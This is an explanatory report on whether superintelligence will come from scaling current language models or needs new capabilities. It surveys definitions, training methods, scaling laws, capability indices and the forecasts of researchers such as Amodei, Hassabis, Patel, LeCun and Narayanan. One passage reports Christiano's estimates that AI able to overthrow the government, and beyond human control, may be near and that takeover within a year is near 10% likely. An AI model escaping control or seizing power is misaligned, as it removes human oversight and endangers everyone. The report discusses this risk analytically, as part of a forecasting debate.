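# Does superintelligence require new capabilities beyond scaling current AI models?

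## What counts as superintelligence, scaling and a new capability?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, requiring only that AI match human ability across nearly all such work. Some researchers expect that more computing power, data and training will be enough to get from today's leading models to superintelligence. Others think the models lack something that enlarging them will not supply, perhaps the ability to learn from experience or to have original ideas.

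The disagreement intensified in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been unproven for 167 years. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the remaining obstacles were "no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, plumbing and experimentation (Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, answered that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, 2026). LeCun regards large language models as a dead end and had left Meta to found a company based on a different method (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). The two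 disagree partly about what counts as superintelligence, since Wang was judging by one very hard problem and LeCun by an everyday skill.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time. Those of 2026 are large language models built on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. These networks contain billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which set how strongly the network's units act on one another. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the dispute by the AI news site Transformer.

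Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has the network predict, piece by piece, what comes next in a vast body of text and other data. After each error, the developer adjusts the weights slightly so that the same error would be smaller. The network picks up whatever helps it predict, such as grammar or chemistry, without anyone programming in the rules. Most of what a finished model knows still comes from this stage.

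A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, and has people reward the answers they prefer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model learns by trial and error on tasks whose answers software can check, such as writing a program that must pass its tests or a proof that must satisfy a proof checker. The software passes or fails each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use comes from this kind of reinforcement learning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that over the past year the later training stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining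 in the computing power they use.

After that, the developer freezes the weights. Every user gets the same weights, and conversations don't change them. Anything a model learns during a task is held in its context, the text it is working from at that moment, and is lost with that context unless other software has saved a copy.

A frozen model's performance still depends on how people run it. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many candidate answers and select one. Test-time compute is the computation used to do this. The model can also look things up or hand a calculation to a code interpreter. Agent software runs the model in a loop, passing it the results of its last action, keeping notes and prompting it for the next step, so that the model can work on one task for hours. A model's time horizon is how long a task it can finish this way, measured in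 the time a skilled person would need.

Scaling means increasing computing power, data, model size, practice during training or computation per answer while keeping the same basic method. Researchers often express overall scale as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. In 2020, scaling mostly meant pretraining a bigger network on more text, so a claim made then that scaling would fall short covered fewer methods than the same claim does now.

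### Three standards of superintelligence

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* traces the idea of superintelligence to the statistician Irving John Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could rewrite itself into ever better versions. Later writers have set different thresholds for what counts as superintelligence.

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, no one can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

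Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and reserve superintelligence for one that beats large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology to 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without a cut-off the experts could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it to solve the problem.

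Behind these descriptions stands a formal measure that two of the report's contributors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance over every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. No computer can calculate the score exactly, but it is useful here as a concept. It treats intelligence as a continuum with no natural threshold for AGI or superintelligence, so anyone who wants a threshold has to choose one.

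The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel chose a lower threshold in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). His forecasts are about AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field".

| Standard | Whom the AI must match or beat | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The best individual humans | Much smarter, in practically every field |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large, coordinated groups of experts | Better on virtually all tasks, and far faster |
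| Patel | The best individual experts | At least equal, in every field |

A system could meet one of these standards and fail another. An AI that equaled the best living specialist in every field but surpassed none of them would be superintelligent by Patel's standard but not by Bostrom's, since it would be no smarter than those specialists. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between AGI and superintelligence, though they grant that it is arguably a form of superintelligence.

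A million fast, well-coordinated copies of an AI that equals the best humans might outdo an entire research field, and so pass the DeepMind test, although no single copy has become more intelligent. Bostrom's test would be harder for them to pass, because a person conversing with one of the copies would be talking only to an equal of the best humans. Conversely, a single slow and very expensive machine with deeper insight than any person could pass Bostrom's test and still be outperformed by ten thousand experts working for a decade.

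This matters to whether scaling is enough, because making more copies takes hardware but no new ideas. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to the step from AGI to superintelligence. If so, the doubtful step is reaching AGI. They acknowledge that human groups draw strength from variety as well as numbers, and that it is an open question how much near-identical language models gain by working together. Some problems also can't be divided into parts.

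Today's models fail all three tests because each requires breadth. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot do his video editor's job. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that even in mathematics, people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

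LeCun's remark about driving is harder to classify. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but their software cannot write an essay, and language models cannot drive. Whether that counts against a claim of superintelligence depends on whether driving is cognitive work. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, would count driving. He rates systems on ten axes, including autonomy, self-revision, embodiment and the accuracy of the system's world model, and combines the ratings in a way that penalises uneven performance. On a scale like that, superintelligence requires autonomy by definition, regardless of the evidence.

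In the later *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely, saying that his argument about when to launch such systems does not depend on where the line is drawn. The argument about scaling does depend on it, as the fleet of copies shows.

### Capabilities and methods

A capability is something a system can do, while a method is a way of building the system. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence concerns only capability, and he allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. People in the current debate often confuse capabilities with methods. For example, the claim that models must be able to learn on the job is about a capability, and it does not imply that the transformer must be replaced, which is a claim about method.

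Models might gain a capability they now lack through scaling alone. The capability might instead require an extension of the current method, such as a memory system added to a transformer. Or it might require a new approach, meaning a change to the basic architecture or to the way the system learns.

World models illustrate the difference. A world model is an internal representation of how an environment works, which lets a system predict what its actions will do. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although they never showed it the board or told it the rules, its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used that representation to play. Prediction alone had produced a kind of world model. In a later experiment with New York City driving directions, a network predicted the turns almost without error, but its implicit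 map of the city was full of impossible routes. Transformer describes both results and calls the evidence mixed. A believer in scaling can see the New York failure as a defect that more varied data would fix. LeCun wants the same capability but would rather design for it from the start, with systems that predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of the next word or pixel.

Genewein and colleagues sort possible changes into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions are additions that a large research community is already pursuing on frontier-scale models: much longer context, working memory, continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skills after the main training), and training for sound decisions in interactive settings. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture, analog hardware, or reinforcement learning in place of pretraining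 on human text. They expect paradigm shifts mainly if evolutions reach a limit, and consider them nearly impossible to forecast.

The line between evolutions and paradigm shifts is blurry. The list of evolutions includes the architectures Mamba and S4, which could replace attention, the transformer's central mechanism. World models count as an evolution when they emerge inside a model or when developers integrate them, but as a possible paradigm shift when the system represents them explicitly. The classification partly reflects how many people at the big laboratories are working on an approach. Two researchers could therefore predict the same machine and still disagree about whether it contained anything new.

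In the same report, Genewein and colleagues describe the present recipe (pretraining, fine-tuning, frozen weights, test-time compute, retrieval and tools) and note a "relatively broad consensus" that it is insufficient for human-level AGI. They add that it will have to evolve. They offer no survey in support, so the remark is best taken as the impression of well-placed insiders. If they are right, the present recipe also falls short of superintelligence, which is a higher bar. But the remark covers only the recipe as it stands, and the laboratories are busy adding to it. A sceptic such as LeCun could accept the remark, and so could someone who expects routine engineering to fill every gap within two years. The report concludes that nobody yet knows whether the current paradigm, suitably extended, can reach AGI.

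### Sufficiency, necessity and timing

Three questions are at stake, and people on all sides slide from one to another.

- Is scaling sufficient? Would more of the present method, with nothing added, produce superintelligence?
- Is something new necessary, and if so, is it an extension or a new approach?
- How soon could the new thing come?

More computing power might be sufficient in principle, but money, electricity or data could run out first. Genewein and colleagues suspect that these practical limits are the more important issue in getting from AGI to superintelligence. Even if scaling is sufficient, a better method could produce superintelligence sooner.

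Whether scaling is enough and whether something new is needed are separate questions, because "new" has more than one meaning. A researcher can hold that scaling alone will fail and also that no new approach is needed, because extensions of current methods will be enough.

Someone who thinks current models lack a necessary capability can still expect superintelligence soon. In June 2025 Patel argued in an essay that AGI was not right around the corner, citing continual learning as a huge bottleneck. In November 2026 he still maintained that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less useful as a result, but he expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. Earlier that year he would have said it would take most of a decade. He shortened his forecast because he now thinks people or AI systems will find what is missing sooner. He expects AI systems that are good at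 AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If they cannot, models could continue to lack these learning capabilities for a long time.

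## What do the researchers on each side expect?

Researchers hold about five positions on how AI might reach superintelligence. Some researchers' views combine two of them, and many researchers moved their forecasts earlier during 2026.

### Scaling with ordinary engineering is enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the current approach to be enough. In a June 2026 essay on AI policy, he argued that over a decade of evidence supports scaling laws, the regular relationships by which models improve as developers use more computing power. He wrote that if these laws continue "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work for days or weeks on its own. That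 is close to Patel's standard of superintelligence.

Amodei's main reason is that progress has been steady. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities behind the swings in public mood. Extrapolating this trend doesn't require knowing which abilities are missing or how models will acquire them. A present weakness is therefore little evidence against the forecast, but the forecast has no other support if the trend slows.

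However, he is not counting on computing power alone. In the same essay, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports that in September 2026 he called AI's growth a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down.

Alexandr Wang's claim that the remaining obstacles are "no longer intelligence" goes further than Amodei's, since Wang treats the necessary intelligence as already present. OpenAI is scaling as hard as any company, but it has also hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer. The hire doesn't show that OpenAI has lost faith in scaling, because a better architecture would save a great deal of money even if the current one could eventually reach superintelligence.

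### One or two big ideas may be missing

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, is close to undecided. In a 2026 podcast interview that Transformer quotes, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He gave a roughly 50% chance that there are "one or two big ideas left that need to be cracked".

His estimate is about AGI, and superintelligence might need more. He expects scaling to need some innovation even in the other 50% of cases. A "big idea" could be a new architecture or a major addition to the transformer, so his estimate doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the transformer must be replaced.

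A second 50% figure from Hassabis is a share of work, not a probability. _AGI, ASI, A*I_, a collection of researchers' remarks, quotes him as saying that his company divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that he is betting AGI will need both.

Hassabis has shortened his AGI forecast. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, writes that he long put AGI at least five to ten years away. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and in June he said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he said two to three years.

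Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than Genewein and colleagues at his own company, who set the bar at the median person. He requires every cognitive ability of the human mind, including original thought. As a test, he has proposed giving an AI only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Few people could do that, so a system that passed would already be some way towards superintelligence.

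Other people who train models are similarly unsure. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra answered with a scenario he thought unlikely, in which models master everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalise properly beyond it, and continual learning remains unsolved.

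John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to models' weak judgement and limited ability to check their own work. He said each new model strikes people as AGI, then starts to feel dumb after about a month. He could not say how many more times that would happen. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought the answer depended on how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip, which nobody knows.

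### Something is missing, but AI will soon help to find it

Patel expects superintelligence soon, even though he said in reply to critics that current models are worse than humans at almost everything. He expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Those AIs would then find what current models lack. He came to this view over about three months in 2026, largely from watching how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. His forecast requires AI to become excellent at AI research before it is good at most other things.

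Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a similar view but expects it sooner. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he predicts that many current limitations, such as models needing far more examples than people do, will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI carries out the whole research process. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

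His colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, largely agree. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group sees a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

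Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration.

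Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a more urgent warning that month, speaking as a private citizen. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put "maybe a 1/3 chance" on superintelligence within one year "if we do not slow". In his introduction, Patel describes this superintelligence as "powerful enough to overthrow the government".

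The paraphrase is fair, though Christiano did not use those words when he gave the figure. He had just described AI systems much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of controlling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes another passage in which Christiano calls it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. The one in three is his estimate of the chance of such a system existing. He put the chance of AI taking over within the year nearer 10% than 1%.

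He said his main short-term worry was the automation of AI development, because it could rapidly increase the quality and quantity of research labour. His estimate therefore does not depend on scaling alone being enough, because the automated researchers could produce superintelligence by making the present method more efficient or by replacing it.

### The current approach cannot get there

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever all deny that enlarging today's language models will produce superintelligence. They disagree about what is wrong with the models, and some of their remedies are incompatible.

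LeCun objects to training models to predict words or pixels. Transformer reports that before he left Meta in 2025, he said scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. He is pessimistic about the current method but not about AI research, and at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 he predicted that a new kind of architecture would displace language models within three to five years. AMI Labs, the company he founded to build his alternative, has since raised over $1 billion without any plans for revenue.

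Marcus, a psychologist, thinks that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. *AI指數級成長？* (林, 2026) recounts his 2022 argument that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He cited research on GPT-3 showing that bigger models still struggled with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Models have since improved enormously at reasoning, though much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which people did not mean by scaling in 2022. Marcus may have been partly right about pretraining, but his warning was a poor guide to what models would soon be able to do. He still expects AI to take a long time to reach anything like the breadth of human ability. In late 2024 he bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not manage eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027.

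Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that language models learn to imitate people when they should be learning from the consequences of their own actions. His former student David Silver left Google DeepMind in 2026 to build a system that learns this way.

However, Sutton is closer to Amodei than to Marcus on the value of computing power. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that exploit more computation usually beat attempts to build human knowledge into a machine. Adding hand-designed rules to a neural network is the kind of thing he was warning against.

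Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, is the mildest of the four. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He did not believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything. In his view, models generalise far worse than people do, and researchers have yet to discover why.

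This is a weaker claim than calling the current approach a dead end. Sutskever expects present methods to keep improving for a while, and he wants to use big computers for whatever replaces them. He guessed that a system that could learn as well as a human, and become superhuman as a result, was five to twenty years away. The early end of that range is near Hassabis's forecast for AGI. The two men differ mainly in how sure they are that an idea is missing.

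### The limit lies outside the method

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the question behind the other positions, how to build a more capable model, matters less than people suppose. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people and institutions kept control. They use the comparison to describe today's AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it.

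The prediction depends on the steps between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, which spread as organisations change their skills, habits and rules. A breakthrough speeds up only the first step, invention. Electric power took about forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and production lines around it.

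Safety-critical fields such as medicine move even more slowly, since mistakes can cause serious harm and regulators want evidence. Even product development can be sped up only so much, because engineers learn what goes wrong from real use. Self-driving cars, for example, needed many years of road testing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, however fast the models improve.

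Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They don't think intelligence is a single scale with animals low down, humans higher and machines about to pass them, as people who predict superintelligence tend to imagine. They prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Humans have much the same brains as in prehistoric times but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. Genewein and colleagues faced the same difficulty, and dealt with it by limiting their imagined experts to the technology of 2010.

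Narayanan and Kapoor also consider chess a misleading precedent. AI far surpasses people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks leave so much room to improve on human performance. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans, particularly those working in teams, at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and people are hard to persuade. They add that capability alone does not give a system power, because people decide what it may control.

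In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This is evidence against the claim that few tasks leave much room to outperform the best humans, though it doesn't settle whether forecasting and persuasion do. The argument that AI will spread slowly is strong for hospitals and factories but weaker for AI research, where the same few companies invent and adopt the tools. If AI can speed up its own development inside those companies, that progress doesn't depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts it.

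In *AI scaling myths* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. But a better method would not remove the delays they describe.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the feedback loop that Patel and Kokotajlo expect. For AI research to take off through better software alone, AIs would have to keep getting much more progress from a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. In his November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave such a takeoff a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

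The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from measurements of progress. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects progress to be extremely rapid compared with nearly any other technology, and he admits that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

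None of them predicts that deep learning will hit a wall. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls this outlook "responsible AI scepticism" and counts Narayanan and Erdil among its holders. Williams, a philosopher who largely shares it, thinks its best arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale. Those believers may still be right about where AI is heading.

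### Rapid progress without faith in scaling

People who expect rapid progress often do not think that scaling is enough. Patel and Kokotajlo forecast superintelligence within a few years while naming things that current models do badly. Hassabis expects AGI by 2029 and gives even odds that a big idea is missing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 meeting that the singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) bases this claim on AI's growing role in science and in its own development. That argument would hold whether the next gains came from bigger models or new ideas.

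The length of someone's forecast is therefore weak evidence of whether they trust scaling or consider it broken. Erdil's forecast is long mainly because he doubts that software improvements can compound fast enough on a fixed supply of computing power.

The dates also refer to different events. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a "timeline" can end when a system is built, when it first affects the physical world, or when humans can no longer change course. Hassabis is forecasting AGI and Erdil is forecasting full automation, which explains part of the gap between their dates.

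| Position | Is scaling sufficient? | Is something new necessary? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering is enough (Amodei, Wang) | Yes, with continued engineering | No new approach | Amodei: powerful AI likely by 2027 or 2028. Wang: arriving now |
| One or two big ideas may be missing (Hassabis) | About 50%, with some innovation | About 50% | AGI in 2028 or 2029 |
| AI will help to find what is missing (Patel, Kokotajlo) | Probably not | Yes, at least better ways of learning | Patel: superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo: probably 2027 |
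| The current approach cannot get there (LeCun, Marcus, Sutton, Sutskever) | No | Yes, but they disagree about what | Sutskever: five to twenty years from 2025. Marcus: not by the end of 2027 |
| The limit lies outside the method (Narayanan and Kapoor, Erdil, Naam) | Narayanan and Kapoor: no. Erdil and Naam: resources matter more | Perhaps, but it would not remove the other limits | Narayanan and Kapoor: decades for large effects. Erdil: full automation around 2040. Naam: no sudden leap soon |

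## How far can scaling go?

The scaling laws behind Amodei's forecast are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. He helped establish them in 2020, when he, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers add parameters, text and computing power. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic.

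### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and B set how much loss comes from having too small a model and too little text, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

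"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The number of arithmetic operations needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens takes about a hundred times as much computing power.

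| | Training operations | Loss L | Loss above the floor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Ten times the parameters and text | 6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| A hundred times the parameters and text | 6 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the loss above the floor. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06. The returns diminish, but they are predictable, which is why companies were willing to spend so much on larger training runs.

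The constants come from one kind of transformer and one collection of text. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected floor was 1.82, slightly above the loss in the table's second row. Developers have also abandoned Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast study by Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han, notes that frontier models now train on up to 100 times more text than that ratio implies, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

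### Why loss does not tell us which abilities will appear

Loss is an average over many tokens. Most of them are routine, and the few that depend on a chemical fact or a step in a proof barely affect the average. A model could therefore become much better at proofs while its loss hardly changed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's own models in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that better prediction is the main source of AI's advances and that other methods mostly harness it. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. (These figures are lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI tested its models on computer code, which is more predictable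 than prose.)

GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the mathematician gave it 47%. Nobody could have predicted from those percentages that the ability to prove major theorems would appear at 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the loss curve itself gives no reason to expect them there.

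Researchers who want to track ability more directly can use the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The index avoids this by combining 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It borrows a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty H. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

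1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − H)))

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so two models can have comparable scores even if they never took the same test.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 to late 2025 as in the two years before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led by September 2026 with 166, 12 points higher. However, a point may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. The index is therefore good evidence that models are improving, but weaker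 evidence about whether the improvement is speeding up.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, used a version of this index to reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum.

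In 2026, by contrast, progress on pretraining loss sped up more than progress on capabilities. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Measures of capability have not sped up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

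Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company did not correct for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

If the curve is roughly right, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all the progress came from later training and from reasoning at test time. Marcus's doubts about pretraining therefore had some basis, although it has since started improving again.

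### How much of the trend comes from size?

Forecasts of scaling usually extrapolate effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three annual rates. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms need only a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. Multiplying the three gains gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years.

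Size accounts for only part of the 11.25-fold growth. Better hardware and higher spending contribute a factor of 3.75, and better algorithms contribute the remaining factor of three, or about 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate, in which algorithms become six times as efficient each year, and this would raise the algorithms' share to about 58%.

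Kaplan's December 2026 article suggests that the higher share is closer to the truth, at least at Anthropic. He wrote that recent gains in capabilities have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. If those Claude models had followed the decade's trend of fourfold annual growth from GPT-4, they would have used more than 10^27.

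Anthropic says most Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. That figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, who announced the figure on the same day as Kaplan, still calls computing power an important foundation for AI research. He also expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much.

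Researchers usually calculate "algorithmic progress" as whatever improvement remains after they account for computing power, so the term is loose. Patel and Han tried to find out what this progress consists of. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe, starting with GPT-2's, and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

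Newer training text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while newer recipes (the architecture, training procedure and settings) made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The text improved mainly because researchers gathered more of the web and filtered it better. In 2019 they kept pages that Reddit users had upvoted, and by 2025 they were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Combining the newest recipe with the newest text made training about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

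Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so their split may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han also think efficiency understates what the recipes contributed, since much architecture research went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

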